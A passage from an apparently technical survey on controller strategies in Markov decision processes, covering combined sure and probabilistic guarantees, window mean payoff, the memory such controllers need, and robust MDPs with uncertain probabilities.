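Suppose the machine can't restart after a full test and stays in a reduced mode that satisfies the first condition forever but breaks the second. The controller can start with k + 1 quick tests in the first round and add one more each round, which keeps the chance of ever using the full test below 2⁻ᵏ. The controller can therefore satisfy the second condition with any probability less than one.

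No controller that guarantees the first condition can satisfy the second with probability one, for the same reason that no strategy for the earlier machine reaches a cost of 1. Such a controller must use the fallback on some runs, and those runs have positive probability. When the first condition must hold surely, the second can therefore hold limit surely but not almost surely. For a single parity condition in an MDP, almost sure and limit sure satisfaction coincide. They differ here only because another condition has to hold on every run.

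Berthon and colleagues call an end-component *very good* if it has a main strategy and the controller can guarantee the first condition from it, even by leaving the component. The distinction between very good and ultra-good components matters when the second condition has a probability threshold. Suppose the machine works with probability 0.8 when it arrives, and otherwise is a faulty model that can satisfy only the first condition. The controller can satisfy the second condition with probability exactly 0.8 if full tests are temporary, but only with any probability below 0.8 if they are permanent. The algorithm therefore looks for very good components when the probability must be greater than the threshold, and also checks the ultra-good ones when the probability may equal it.

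A designer with several conditions to satisfy surely and several to satisfy almost surely can merge each group into one parity condition on a larger graph. This merging does not work for conditions that each have their own probability threshold.

*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) describes several extensions. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Piterman, 2019) studies the problem when the environment contains both chance and an adversary. In the machine example, the adversary might be an operator who chooses when to run the machine, while chance decides whether each quick test passes. The second condition must then hold with probability one whatever the operator does.

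*Mixing Probabilistic and non-Probabilistic Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Guha and Raskin, 2020) studies a problem in which each condition may have to hold surely, almost surely, with positive probability or on at least one run, and the requirement can combine these demands with "and", "or" and "not". Gaba notes that the controller may then need to randomise. For example, if it chooses only once between a left door and a right door, and must choose each with positive probability, it can satisfy both demands only by choosing at random.

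### A good average within bounded stretches

In the previous section, a controller could keep its mean payoff above a threshold and still need more than a thousand steps to recover from one bad phase. Bad phases can even grow without limit. If the rewards are one 0 and one 2, then two 0s and two 2s, then three of each, and so on, the mean payoff is 1, but each stretch of 0s is longer than the last.

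*Window mean payoff* rules this out. A window opens at each step and closes once the average reward since that step reaches a threshold λ. The *fixed* version sets a length ℓ and requires that, from some point on, every window closes within ℓ steps. The *bounded* version requires only that such an ℓ exists for each run. In the sequence above, a window with λ = 1 that opens at the start of k zeros takes 2k steps to close, so the run fails both versions. If the rewards alternated between 0 and 2, every window would close within two steps.

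Gaba uses two thresholds, a lower one α that must hold surely and a higher one β that must hold almost surely or limit surely. A graph with three states, with ℓ = 2, α = 1 and β = 5, shows that the almost-sure and limit-sure conditions differ. At the first state, the controller can stay, which keeps the average at 1, or move to the second. From there, it moves at random either back to the first state or on to the third, where it earns 5 per step forever. A round trip from the first state to the second and back earns less than 1 per step, so it leaves a window open after two steps.

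To reach the third state with probability one, the controller has to keep trying until it succeeds. But if every try failed, the run would contain infinitely many windows that did not close in time, which breaks the guarantee. So the controller cannot satisfy α surely and β almost surely. It can satisfy β limit surely, by trying N times and then staying at the first state. If each try succeeds with probability ½, ten tries are enough for a probability above 0.999.

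The length limit causes the difficulty. If the guarantee were only an ordinary mean payoff of at least 1, the controller could keep trying forever, waiting longer after each try. The losses would then have no effect on the long-run average, and the controller would reach the third state with probability one.

The algorithm for the limit-sure version works in the same order as the one for deadlines. It first deletes every state from which the controller cannot guarantee α, then searches the remaining graph for states from which the controller can achieve β almost surely without leaving that graph. Checking the two thresholds separately on the original graph would not be enough, because the only way to a better average might lead through a state where the guarantee fails.

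The almost-sure version takes more work. The algorithm starts with a set of states from which the controller can guarantee β itself, and repeatedly enlarges it:

1. Find the chance states outside the set that might enter it on the next move but might not.
2. Find the states from which the controller can visit those chance states infinitely often with probability one, while every α window always closes in time. Add them to the set.
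3. Add every state from which the controller can force its way into the set. Repeat until step 2 finds nothing new.

Each time the controller visits one of the chance states, it has at least some fixed positive probability of entering the set, so it eventually enters the set with probability one. A run that never enters the set still satisfies α.

Gaba shows that both problems are in NP ∩ coNP for bounded windows. For fixed windows, both take polynomial time if ℓ is measured by its value rather than its number of digits. These are the same complexity classes as for a single threshold. The memory requirements change much more. In the table, n is the number of states and w is the largest reward or loss on any move. Where the table gives a range, some graphs need the lower amount of memory, and the upper amount is always enough. The last two rows omit constant factors.

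| Requirement | Memory, fixed window | Memory, bounded window |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, surely | ℓ − 1 to ℓ | Memoryless |
| One threshold, almost surely | ℓ − 1 to ℓ | Memoryless |
| α surely, β almost surely | max(n, ℓ) to nℓ | nw to n³w |
| α surely, β limit surely | Exponential in n, plus ℓ | Exponential in n |

The third row depends on the rewards because the controller has to count its repairs. In one example with bounded windows and α = 0, each attempt to reach a better part of the graph loses 30 units, and a loop on the way earns 1 per step. The controller could meet the guarantee alone by staying in the loop for ever, and it would never use the loop if it only had to achieve β. To satisfy both, it must go round the loop at least 30 times per attempt, which takes 31 memory elements.

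The exponential entries arise because the controller has to track when to stop trying. Suppose the better area lies behind a row of ten chance states, and at each one a fair coin either moves the controller forward or sends it back to the start. The controller needs ten heads in a row, which takes 2,046 tosses on average and about 9,400 for a 99% chance of success. If tossing breaks the guarantee, the controller must eventually stop, so it has to count its tosses until then. Each chance state added to the row roughly doubles the number of tosses it has to count.

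The limit-sure requirement is easier to satisfy than the almost-sure one, but its strategies can need far more memory. This happens only on graphs where the almost-sure requirement is impossible, because any strategy that satisfies the almost-sure requirement also satisfies the limit-sure one.

### What probability one buys

Clemente and Raskin's *beyond almost-sure problem* relaxes the worst-case requirement so that the mean payoff must exceed μ with probability one instead of on every run. The expected value must still exceed ν.

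This makes more of the graph usable. In the previous section's running example, the controller had to give up component A because an adversary could make it lose every gamble. But by the law of large numbers, a controller that gambles there forever has a mean payoff of 4 with probability one. Under the relaxed requirement with μ = 0, it can therefore settle in A without any repairs, which raises the best expected value from 3 to 4.

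Requiring limits to hold only with probability one also makes it possible to meet combinations of limits that no controller can guarantee on every run. Suppose the server with two configurations must keep its long-run time per task at 24 or less and its energy at 10 or less. If an adversary sends only heavy tasks, the server can run at most 4/13 of them in the slow configuration without exceeding the time limit, so its energy is at least 15. Under the nominal model, a server that runs 47% of tasks in the slow configuration, in long blocks, meets both limits with probability one.

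With several rewards, relaxing the worst-case guarantee to one that holds with probability one also makes the problem easier to solve. Clemente and Raskin show that this beyond almost-sure problem is in P however many rewards there are, and that finite memory is enough. The worst-case version is coNP-complete. The relaxed problem is easier because it has no adversary. If chance decides all of the environment's moves, a controller's long-run behaviour in an end-component can be described by how often it makes each move. These frequencies satisfy linear equations, because the controller must leave each state as often as it enters it, and chance splits the moves in known proportions. The average rewards are also linear in the frequencies, so a system of linear inequalities can express all the thresholds. With a single reward, relaxing the guarantee no longer changes the complexity class, since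 the worst-case version is now in P as well.

### Thresholds met with a given probability

A designer can relax the guarantee further by requiring the mean payoff to exceed μ only with some probability, such as 0.9. Suppose one route yields 1 per step, while another leads with probability 0.95 to a component that yields 3 per step and otherwise to a dead end that yields −1 per step. If the mean payoff must exceed 0 surely or almost surely, the controller has to take the first route. If the required probability is 0.9, it can take the second, which raises its expected mean payoff from 1 to 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8.

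*Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2017) combines such thresholds with expected values. With several rewards, the requirement can be read in two ways. In the *joint* reading, a run must meet all the thresholds at once with the given probability. In the other, each threshold has its own probability, and different runs may miss different thresholds.

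In the server example, the probability of meeting both limits can be much lower than the probability of meeting each one. Suppose the limits are 10 units of time and 5 of energy. Keeping the time below 10 requires using the fast configuration almost constantly, and keeping the energy below 5 requires using the slow one most of the time, so a run meets both limits with probability zero. But a server that chooses one configuration by a fair coin toss at the start and keeps it forever meets each limit with probability ½.

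Clemente and Raskin report that the joint problem is in P and that the version with separate probabilities takes exponential time. In the joint version, a run either meets all the thresholds or counts as a failure. With separate probabilities, it also matters which of the 2ᵈ possible subsets of the d thresholds each run meets.

### When the nominal model is wrong

An almost-sure guarantee is only as reliable as the model that supplies the probabilities, but how accurate the model must be depends on the condition being guaranteed.

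For logical conditions in a finite MDP, it matters only which probabilities are positive. If the coin comes up heads one time in a hundred instead of one in two, the controller still eventually gets heads with probability one, though it needs 100 tosses on average. Gaba notes that the same is true of the problem with two window thresholds, one sure and one almost sure. The guarantee therefore holds even if the designer has badly misjudged the odds, as long as the true chance of each outcome always stays above some fixed positive level.

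A chance that stays positive but keeps shrinking is not enough. Suppose a worn part makes each attempt less likely to succeed than the last, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The chance of never succeeding is then

½ × ¾ × ⅞ × … ≈ 0.29,

although no single attempt is hopeless.

The mean payoff achieved with probability one depends on the exact probabilities, whereas a sure guarantee does not. The gamble in component A, which ends in 17 or −1, has a positive average only if the controller wins more than one time in eighteen. If the true rate is one in twenty, the mean payoff is −0.05 with probability one.

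Moves that the model leaves out are a more serious problem. The swing bridge has probability zero in the commuter's model, so a plan can meet the deadline almost surely without accounting for it. Similarly, an attacker who wants the controller to fail can produce the one sequence of outcomes to which the model gives probability zero, and can keep producing it.

I would therefore accept a guarantee with probability one where failure requires an endless streak of bad luck in a physical process that nobody controls, and where engineers have checked that the process does not wear out. Such a guarantee offers very little protection against failures caused by people or by faults outside the model.

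Combining the two kinds of guarantee limits the damage when the almost-sure condition fails. This happens if the machine's quick tests never pass, because the shutdowns then never stop. The controller still passes a full test in every round, and the shutdowns become steadily rarer because each round allows one more quick test than the last.

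## What memory adds

Every strategy so far that meets both thresholds keeps some record of the past. The commuter counts delays, the controller in component C adds up its rewards during each phase, and the machine with quick tests counts its rounds without limit. The record matters because a gamble can be safe after one history and unsafe after another that leads to the same state.

### Why a coin is no substitute

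A memoryless controller can still randomise. Suppose the controller in C gambles with probability p on every visit to the base state and plays safe otherwise. Its expected value under the nominal model is 1 + p per step. If an adversary makes it lose every gamble, it still averages 1 − 3p/2 per step with probability one, by the law of large numbers. With p = 0.6, these values are 1.6 and 0.1, so the controller seems to meet a worst-case threshold of 0 without memory.

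But this guarantee holds only with probability one, and it depends on the controller's own coin flips. For every p above zero, there is a possible run in which the controller gambles every time and always loses, giving a mean payoff of −½. With p = 0 the expected value is 1, so no memoryless controller that satisfies the guarantee on every run can do better than 1. Bruyère and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out randomising in general, because if a controller keeps giving a risky move some fixed positive probability, one of its possible runs takes that move every time.

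An adversary that cannot predict the coin cannot bring about this run, so a designer who trusts the controller's random number generator might accept the coin when the requirement is a long-run average. The coin would not be acceptable for a deadline, because a finite streak of bad tosses can make the controller miss it.

### Paying back a loss

How much memory a controller needs depends on how large its losses can be. Bruyère and colleagues show this with a family of small graphs, one for each whole number X. At the base state, the controller chooses between a safe round and a gamble, each lasting two steps. The safe round yields 2 in total, while the gamble yields X + 5 or −X, each with probability ½. Always playing safe yields 1 per step, and always gambling yields an average of 5/4 per step. The worst-case threshold is 0, and the expectation threshold is between 1 and 5/4.

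To average more than 1, the controller has to keep gambling. After a loss of X, it needs ⌊X/2⌋ + 1 safe rounds to bring the sum above zero. If X is 10, six safe rounds turn −10 into 2. A controller that plays six safe rounds after each loss and otherwise keeps gambling earns 15 in 2 steps half the time and 2 in 14 steps the other half. Its average is 17/16, or 1.0625, per step. It needs seven memory elements, one for gambling and six for counting the safe rounds.

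No deterministic controller can do this with fewer memory elements. If a controller with finite memory loses every gamble, it eventually repeats a cycle of behaviour. At least one such cycle must contain a gamble. Otherwise every long losing streak would make the controller play safe for ever, and since such a streak eventually occurs with probability one, the controller's expected value would be 1. That cycle must contain more than X/2 safe rounds per gamble to have a positive sum. The controller needs a different memory element for each visit to the base state within the cycle, so it needs at least ⌊X/2⌋ + 2 elements.

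| X | Memory elements needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 502 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,002 |

The combined strategy for mean payoff has to store its position within a phase of K or L steps, a running sum between −KW and KW, where W is the largest reward or loss on any move, and a count of the N steps it takes to reach a good component. Bruyère and colleagues show that K, L and N need be at most polynomial in the sizes of the graph and the nominal model and in the values of the rewards and thresholds. Pseudo-polynomial memory is therefore always enough, and the family above shows that it is sometimes necessary.

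### A losing loop worth staying in

A controller with finite memory has to give up every losing component, however good its expected value, but one with infinite memory does not. Bruyère and colleagues show this with an example whose worst-case threshold is −3/2. The controller starts in a two-step loop that yields 4 with probability 9/10 and −4 with probability 1/10. After each round, it can leave for good and receive −1 per step forever.

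Staying in the loop earns ½ × (9/10 × 4 − 1/10 × 4) = 8/5 per step on average. But if an adversary makes every round pay −4, the mean payoff is −2 per step, which is below the threshold of −3/2. The exit is safe because its mean payoff is −1.

A controller with finite memory has a mean payoff of at most −1. If it has k memory elements and is still in the loop after k losses in a row, it has returned to the start of the loop with the same memory element twice, so it would stay forever if the losses continued. To be safe, it must leave before then. Under the nominal model, a streak of k losses eventually occurs with probability one, so the controller leaves with probability one and its mean payoff is −1.

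Now let the controller store the exact sum of its rewards. It plays one round, then leaves as soon as the sum is zero or less. If it leaves, its mean payoff is −1. If it never leaves, the sum stays positive, so its mean payoff is at least 0. Both values are above the threshold.

To find the chance of leaving, let r be the probability that the sum ever falls 4 below its current level. It does so at once with probability 1/10. After a win, it has to fall by 4 twice. Hence

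r = 1/10 + (9/10) · r²,

which has the solutions 1/9 and 1. The sum tends to rise, so there is some chance that it never falls below its current level, and r must be 1/9. The controller leaves if it loses the first round, or if it wins that round and the sum later falls back to zero:

1/10 + 9/10 × 1/9 = 2/10.

In the other 8/10 of cases it stays for ever, and its mean payoff is 8/5 with probability one. The expected value is

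8/10 × 8/5 − 2/10 × 1 = 27/25 = 1.08.

(Bruyère and colleagues give the chance of leaving as 1/9, which is correct only once the controller is already 4 ahead. They conclude that the expected value is at least −1/9. With 2/10, the same argument gives −1/5, which is still better than the −1 that finite memory allows.)

The controller can do better by tolerating a deficit. If it leaves only when the sum reaches −4m, for some whole number m of at least 1, the sum has to fall by 4 a total of m times, which has probability 9⁻ᵐ. The expected value is then

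8/5 × (1 − 9⁻ᵐ) − 9⁻ᵐ = 8/5 − (13/5) · 9⁻ᵐ.

| Leaves when the sum is | Chance of leaving | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to 0 or below | 0.2 | 1.08 |
| −4 | 0.11 | 1.311 |
| −8 | 0.012 | 1.568 |
| −12 | 0.0014 | 1.596 |
| −20 | 0.000017 | 1.59996 |

A finite deficit has no effect on a long-run average, so all of these strategies are safe. No safe strategy, including these, reaches 8/5. A controller that never leaves has a mean payoff of −2 if it loses every round. A controller that leaves on some run does so after a finite history, which has positive probability, and then receives −1 per step.

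A controller with finite memory cannot copy this plan because it can store the sum only up to some limit. Suppose the limit is 40 and the true sum is 4,000. Ten losses in a row bring the stored sum to zero, and the controller leaves although the true sum is still 3,960.

### The best value with unlimited memory

Infinite memory adds much less inside a winning component. In C, a controller with finite memory can get arbitrarily close to the best expected value of 2 but cannot reach it, because it must spend a positive fraction of its time repairing losses. Bruyère and colleagues close this gap with infinite memory by making the phases longer and longer, so that the fraction of time spent on repairs tends to zero.

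In their version, the controller repairs a phase only if its sum is zero or less. When phases keep getting longer, an adversary can let most of them end barely above zero, and the mean payoff then falls to exactly 0, which is not above the threshold. Repairing every phase that falls short of a fixed positive margin prevents this. Suppose phase i consists of i gambles, and the controller follows it with i safe rounds whenever the phase has paid less than ¼ per step. Even if the controller loses all i gambles, the phase and its repair pay −i + 2i = i in 4i steps, or ¼ per step. The worst-case mean payoff is therefore at least ¼. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that phase i needs a repair is at most e^(−0.245i). These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one the controller makes only finitely many repairs and its mean payoff is exactly 2.

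For losing components, Bruyère and colleagues gave an example but no general method. Clemente and Raskin supplied one. Shift the rewards so that the worst-case threshold is 0, and let v be a positive number slightly below the best expected value of the component. The controller plays for a good average in phases of K steps, numbered from 0, and keeps the exact sum of its rewards since the start. It switches permanently to a safe strategy in either of two cases:

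- at some point during phase i, for i of at least 1, the sum is not above v · iK/2;
- at the end of phase i, the sum is not above v · (i + 1)K.

If the controller never switches, the sum grows at a rate of at least about v/2 per step, so the mean payoff is positive. In general the sum has to keep rising, but in the risky loop it only had to avoid falling too far, because the threshold there is well below zero.

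The designer can make the chance of switching arbitrarily small. The controller earns more than v per step on average, so the probability of failing either condition in a given phase falls exponentially with the number of steps played so far. Over all phases, these probabilities form a geometric series whose sum tends to zero as K grows.

This makes the algorithm simpler than the one for finite memory. It still deletes the states from which no strategy is safe, but no longer has to separate winning components from losing ones. For a single reward, the supremum is the highest expected mean payoff in the MDP that remains. In the running example with components A, B and C, the supremum rises from 3 to 4, because the controller can now stay in A for as long as its gambles go well. As for finite memory, Clemente and Raskin place the problem in NP ∩ coNP when one reward has a worst-case limit,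 and prove that it is coNP-complete when several do.

Their example has two rewards, both of which must stay above zero on every run. One component averages 5 on the first reward and 15 on the second, and is safe. The other averages 15 and 5, but an adversary can push the second reward below zero there. A controller with finite memory has to settle in the safe component, so it gets at most 5 on the first reward. A controller with infinite memory can choose a component by a fair coin toss and bring both expected values arbitrarily close to 10.

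### All or nothing for logical conditions

The gap between finite and infinite memory can be as wide as possible when the second requirement is a logical condition. For example, a machine must pass infinitely many tests on every run and should shut down only finitely often. A full test always passes but requires a shutdown, while a quick test passes with probability ½.

A controller with infinite memory can allow one more quick test in each round than in the round before, and the second condition holds with probability one. Berthon and colleagues prove that with finite memory the probability is zero. A controller with finite memory has to put a fixed limit on the number of quick tests in a row, or it might never pass a test again, and with any fixed limit the shutdowns never stop. If the machine cannot restart after a full test, the probability is still zero with finite memory, while a controller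 with infinite memory can achieve any probability below one.

In a winning component, a repair once every billion steps barely lowers the mean payoff. But if shutdowns may occur only finitely often, a shutdown once every billion rounds still violates the condition, so lengthening the rounds up to some fixed limit does not help.

Finite memory is enough if the second requirement is only to reach a target once, because after reaching it the controller only has to meet the first requirement. Berthon and colleagues show that this holds whether the controller must reach the target with probability one or only with some given probability.

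### Meeting, attaining and computing a value

If a finite controller can approach a value without reaching it, a designer might want one of three things: a controller that meets a given target, such as a probability of 0.999; a controller that attains the best possible value, whatever that is; or only to know the exact value. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) shows that these requests differ in difficulty.

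These games contain a controller, an adversary and chance. The controller must satisfy a hard condition on every run and should also satisfy a second condition with high probability. This differs slightly from the combined requirement because the adversary acts in both parts, whereas the combined requirement's expectation threshold assumes the nominal model. The controller must be deterministic and have finite memory.

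In their introductory example, the controller can stay where it is or try for a goal. After a try, the adversary either lets it through to the goal or makes it toss a fair coin, which leads to the goal or back to the start. The hard condition is that the controller makes only finitely many tries. If the adversary always chooses the coin, a controller that stops after N tries reaches the goal with probability

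1 − 2⁻ᴺ.

With enough tries, a safe controller can meet any target below 1, but none can reach the best value, 1, because each must stop trying at some point. Adding a penalty for breaking the hard condition would not solve this. A controller that tries forever breaks the condition only if every toss fails, which has probability zero, so even an enormous penalty would not lower its average value.

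The example also shows why attainment is hard to analyse. A common method in game theory is to fix a best strategy for the adversary and solve the simpler problem that remains. If the adversary always lets the controller through, the value is still 1, but the controller can now attain it with a single try, so fixing the strategy has changed whether the value can be attained. For a broad class of conditions, Yamauchi and Tei prove that the adversary always has some memoryless strategy that preserves the value, whether it can be attained, and the set of states from which the controller can be safe.

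That class consists of *Streett conditions*. Each is a list of rules of the form "if this happens infinitely often, then that must happen infinitely often too". For example, every type of request that keeps arriving must keep receiving service. The table shows how difficult the three requests are when the hard condition and the second condition are both Streett conditions.

| Request | Complexity |
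|---|---|
| Decide whether a finite controller can meet a given target | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether a finite controller can attain the best value | Pᴺᴾ-complete |
| Compute the best value as an exact fraction | FPᴺᴾ-complete |

A problem is in **Pᴺᴾ** if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it given a device that instantly answers any question in NP. Each question can depend on earlier answers. **FPᴺᴾ** is the corresponding class for problems whose answer is a number or a string instead of yes or no. Unless NP equals coNP, deciding whether the best value is attainable is strictly harder than deciding whether a given target is attainable.

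The extra difficulty comes from having to compare two unknown values. Suppose the adversary can choose between two branches. The first gives the controller exactly 6/128 at best. The second is a series of tries whose value approaches 7/128 but never reaches it. The overall value is then 6/128, and the controller attains it by trying enough times in the second branch. If the second branch approaches only 5/128, the overall value is 5/128 and the controller cannot attain it. In larger games, each of these values can depend on the answer to a hard problem.

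To show how difficult exact values are to compute, Yamauchi and Tei start from any series of questions in NP in which later questions may depend on earlier answers. They build a game whose value, after a simple conversion, is a whole number whose base-three digits are the answers, so computing this one value answers the whole series. The construction also works without any hard condition, so exact values are just as difficult to compute in ordinary stochastic games with Streett conditions.

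For parity conditions, the first two requests are easier. If at least one of the two conditions has a fixed number of priorities, both requests are in NP ∩ coNP.

Their other main result limits the size of a controller that attains the best value. It covers a wider range of hard conditions, and any reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on which states the run visits infinitely often. Let n be the number of states from which a finite controller can be safe. For each chance state among them, take the least common denominator of its probabilities, and let Q be the product of these denominators. Let R be the smallest whole number that turns every reward into a whole number when multiplied by it. Then one controller with at most

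2^(O(n log(n + 1))) · Q · (1 + log R)

memory elements is safe from all n states and attains the best value wherever any finite controller can.

A six-state graph shows why Q and R appear. The adversary either gives the controller a fixed reward of 1 − 1/R or lets it try for a reward of 1, with a success probability of 1/Q per try. To attain the best value of 1 − 1/R, the controller has to keep trying until the chance that every try fails is at most 1/R. With Q = 100 and R = 1,000, this takes 688 tries, which the controller has to count. Doubling Q or squaring R roughly doubles the number of tries.

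Yamauchi and Tei do not give an efficient general method for constructing such controllers. The bound can be very large even when the graph's probabilities have short descriptions, because Q can be exponentially large in the length of the input. Yamauchi and Tei developed many of the proof ideas with the AI tool Codex.

### Controllers that somebody has to build

Bruyère and colleagues consider infinite-memory strategies ill-suited to real controllers, so they define the combined requirement for finite-memory strategies only. In the risky loop, this restriction lowers the best expected value from nearly 8/5 to −1, but most of that difference comes from measuring performance over an infinite run.

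A controller can keep a balance that starts at 10, rises by 1 after each win up to a maximum of 10, and falls by 1 after each loss. It leaves the loop when the balance reaches 0. This controller has finite memory and is safe. If it never leaves, its total reward never falls more than 40 below zero. Under the nominal model, the balance takes 10 rounds on average to fall from 10 to 9, another 100 to fall from 9 to 8, and another 910 to fall from 8 to 7. Each further step takes about nine times as long as the one before, so the controller stays in the loop for about 4.9 billion rounds on average, or 155 years at one round per second.

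During that time the controller earns about 8/5 per step. Its expected mean payoff is still −1, the same as for a controller that leaves at once, because nothing that happens before the exit affects mean payoff. Raising the maximum balance from 10 to 11 extends the average stay to about 1,400 years without changing the expected mean payoff.

It is also not hard to build a controller that stores the exact sum for as long as any machine will last. The sum rises by 3.2 per round on average. If the controller counts in units of 4, a 64-bit counter could run at a billion rounds per second for more than 300 years without overflowing.

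For a system with a limited life, a large gap between the finite-memory and infinite-memory values is a sign that the payoff may be the wrong one to use. The designer would do better to measure the total reward over the system's expected lifetime, or to require a good average within bounded stretches. The same applies to the machine with two kinds of test. If it allows 30 quick tests before each full test, it shuts down about once in a billion rounds, and few owners would care that in theory it shuts down infinitely often.

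The infinite-memory value is still useful as an upper limit. If even a controller with unlimited memory cannot meet the expectation threshold, the designer has to lower one of the thresholds or change the system. If meeting it requires unlimited memory, a controller with a capped counter may be good enough for as long as the system will run.

There is little reason to use infinite memory inside a winning component. In C, a controller with ever longer phases gains at most a tiny amount over one with long fixed phases, and its bad stretches keep getting longer. After a million steps, it gambles for about 2,000 steps before checking whether it needs a repair, which can take another 2,000. A controller with fixed phases of 18 steps has an expected value of 1.999 and repairs a bad phase within 10 steps.

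*Finite-memory Strategies for Almost-sure Energy-MeanPayoff Objectives in MDPs*, by Dantam and Mayr (2024), studies a controller that must avoid running out of energy while keeping the long-run average of a second reward positive, both with probability one. Finite memory is enough, but the controller may need exponentially many memory elements, even if it can randomise. If a parity condition replaces the second reward, the controller may need infinite memory.

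A controller can need little hardware even if its strategy uses many memory elements. The 500,002 elements for X = 1,000,000 fit into a 19-bit counter, and each extra bit doubles the number of elements the counter can represent. The number of elements matters more when an engineer writes the strategy as a table with one row per element, or checks the controller by exploring every combination of state and memory element. With the same counter, a graph with 1,000 states would give about 500 million combinations.

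## When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

The combined requirement treats the nominal model's probabilities as exact when computing the average and doesn't use them for the guarantee. Designers often know the probabilities only approximately. For example, an engineer may know that running a machine fast causes a breakdown in 10% to 50% of periods, but not the exact rate. A *robust MDP* describes this situation with a set of possible models, called the *uncertainty set*, and an adversary that picks the model that is worst for the controller.

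Suppose the machine earns 8 per period if it runs slowly, and never breaks down at that speed. Running fast earns 10, but the machine then breaks down with probability p. A broken machine earns nothing for one period and then works again. The uncertainty set contains every p from 0.1 to 0.5, and the nominal model has p = 0.1.

Most of the theory uses a *discounted* return, in which a reward t periods ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some fixed γ below 1. With γ = 0.9, always running slowly returns 8/(1 − 0.9) = 80. Always running fast returns 10/(0.1 + 0.09p) on average, which is 91.7 under the nominal model and 69.0 if p is 0.5. The *robust return* of a strategy is its expected return under the worst model in the set, so it is 80 for running slowly and 69.0 for running fast.

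### The robust Bellman equation

The commuter's backward equations used an average for chance and a maximum for an opponent. A robust MDP needs both operations, because the adversary picks a probability distribution and chance then picks the next state. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, and let P(s, a) be the set of distributions that the adversary may choose from. The best robust return v(s) satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*:

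v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over q in P(s, a) of Σ q(s′) · v(s′) ].

For the machine, the solution is 80 when it is working and 72 when it is broken. Running it slowly gives 8 + 0.9 × 80 = 80. Running it fast gives at worst 10 + 0.9 × (½ × 80 + ½ × 72) = 78.4, so the best robust strategy is to run it slowly.

An algorithm can solve the equation by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes this operation as a contraction, which means each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With a starting guess of zero, the error for the machine is at most about 0.002 after 100 rounds.

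The equation is valid only if the adversary's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another. Such a set is called *(s, a)-rectangular* because it is a product of separate sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. A weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, lets the choices for different actions in the same state depend on each other. A similar equation then holds for convex sets, but the controller may need to randomise. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two states and two actions in which the best strategy takes the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

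The modern theory dates from two 2005 papers, Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Iyengar with first showing that rectangular sets allow a recursive equation. Grand-Clément traces the field back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave.

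### An average under the worst model

A robust return is still an average, as in maxmin expected utility, and single runs can fall below it. Suppose the controller runs the machine fast until the second breakdown and slowly from then on. Its robust return is 74.9. But if the machine breaks down in each of its first two working periods, the return is only

10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.9⁴ × 80 = 70.6.

This happens with probability ¼ under the worst model and 1/100 under the nominal one. A guarantee of 74 on the robust return therefore allows results that a worst-case threshold of 74 would forbid.

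The two guarantees are the same when the set contains every distribution over the permitted moves. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst model for always running fast would be p = 1. The robust return would be 10/0.19 = 52.6, which is also the return of the worst possible run. A set with only one model gives an ordinary MDP.

### Giving up some robust return for a better average

The machine's best robust strategy returns 80 under every model, but running fast would return 91.7 under the nominal model. A designer can recover some of the difference by setting a minimum robust return and maximising the nominal return among the strategies that meet it.

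With a threshold of 74, a memoryless controller can run the machine fast with probability up to 0.45 in each working period, which gives a nominal return of 85.5, but a controller that counts breakdowns does better.

| Strategy | Nominal return | Robust return |
|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 80 | 80 |
| Fast until the first breakdown | 86.7 | 77.1 |
| Fast until the second breakdown | 89.6 | 74.9 |
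| Fast until the third breakdown | 90.8 | 73.4 |
| Always fast | 91.7 | 69.0 |

Counting breakdowns works because they are evidence about p. The second breakdown comes after 20 fast periods on average if the nominal model is right, but after only four if p is 0.5, so the controller then stops taking the risk much sooner. Memory is useful here even though each objective alone has an optimal memoryless strategy. The robust returns in the table also hold if the adversary can choose a new p every period, since the highest p is always its best choice.

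Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the whole trade-off curve instead of fixing a threshold. They maximise

λ × nominal return + (1 − λ) × robust return

for every λ between 0 and 1. When only the rewards are uncertain, and independently so in each state, this is a linear programme whose objective changes with λ. The algorithm solves it at one end of the range and then moves to a neighbouring solution each time the best solution changes.

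Weighted sums find the whole curve here, although they missed the best safe plan for the commuter. Tossing a coin between two strategies gives a robust return at least as high as the average of their robust returns, so randomising fills any gap in the curve between them. Tossing a coin between two of the commuter's plans would not fill the gap, because the longest possible journey would still be that of the plan with the longer worst case.

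Xu and Mannor's example is a machine that becomes more expensive to run as it ages, with each running cost known only to within an interval. The strategy with the lowest nominal cost has an expected cost of 16.79 under the nominal model and 29.28 in the worst case. The most robust strategy has an expected cost of 18.76 under the nominal model and 25.68 in the worst case. Accepting a 12% higher nominal cost therefore lowers the worst-case cost by 12%.

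The method does not extend to uncertain transition probabilities, as a small counterexample from Xu and Mannor shows. The controller can reach the same decision by two routes, and must then choose between a sure reward of 5 and a gamble that pays 8 under the nominal model and 4 under the worst one. The first route never leads to this decision under the nominal model, so only the worst case matters and the sure reward is better. The second route leads to it under both models, so if they are weighted equally, the gamble is better, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. The best choice depends on the route taken, so no memoryless strategy is optimal.

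### Choosing among strategies that tie

Sometimes a designer can improve performance under other models without lowering the robust return. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that several strategies can share the best robust return and still differ widely when the environment is less hostile, as with the wind around a drone, which does not respond to the drone's plans.

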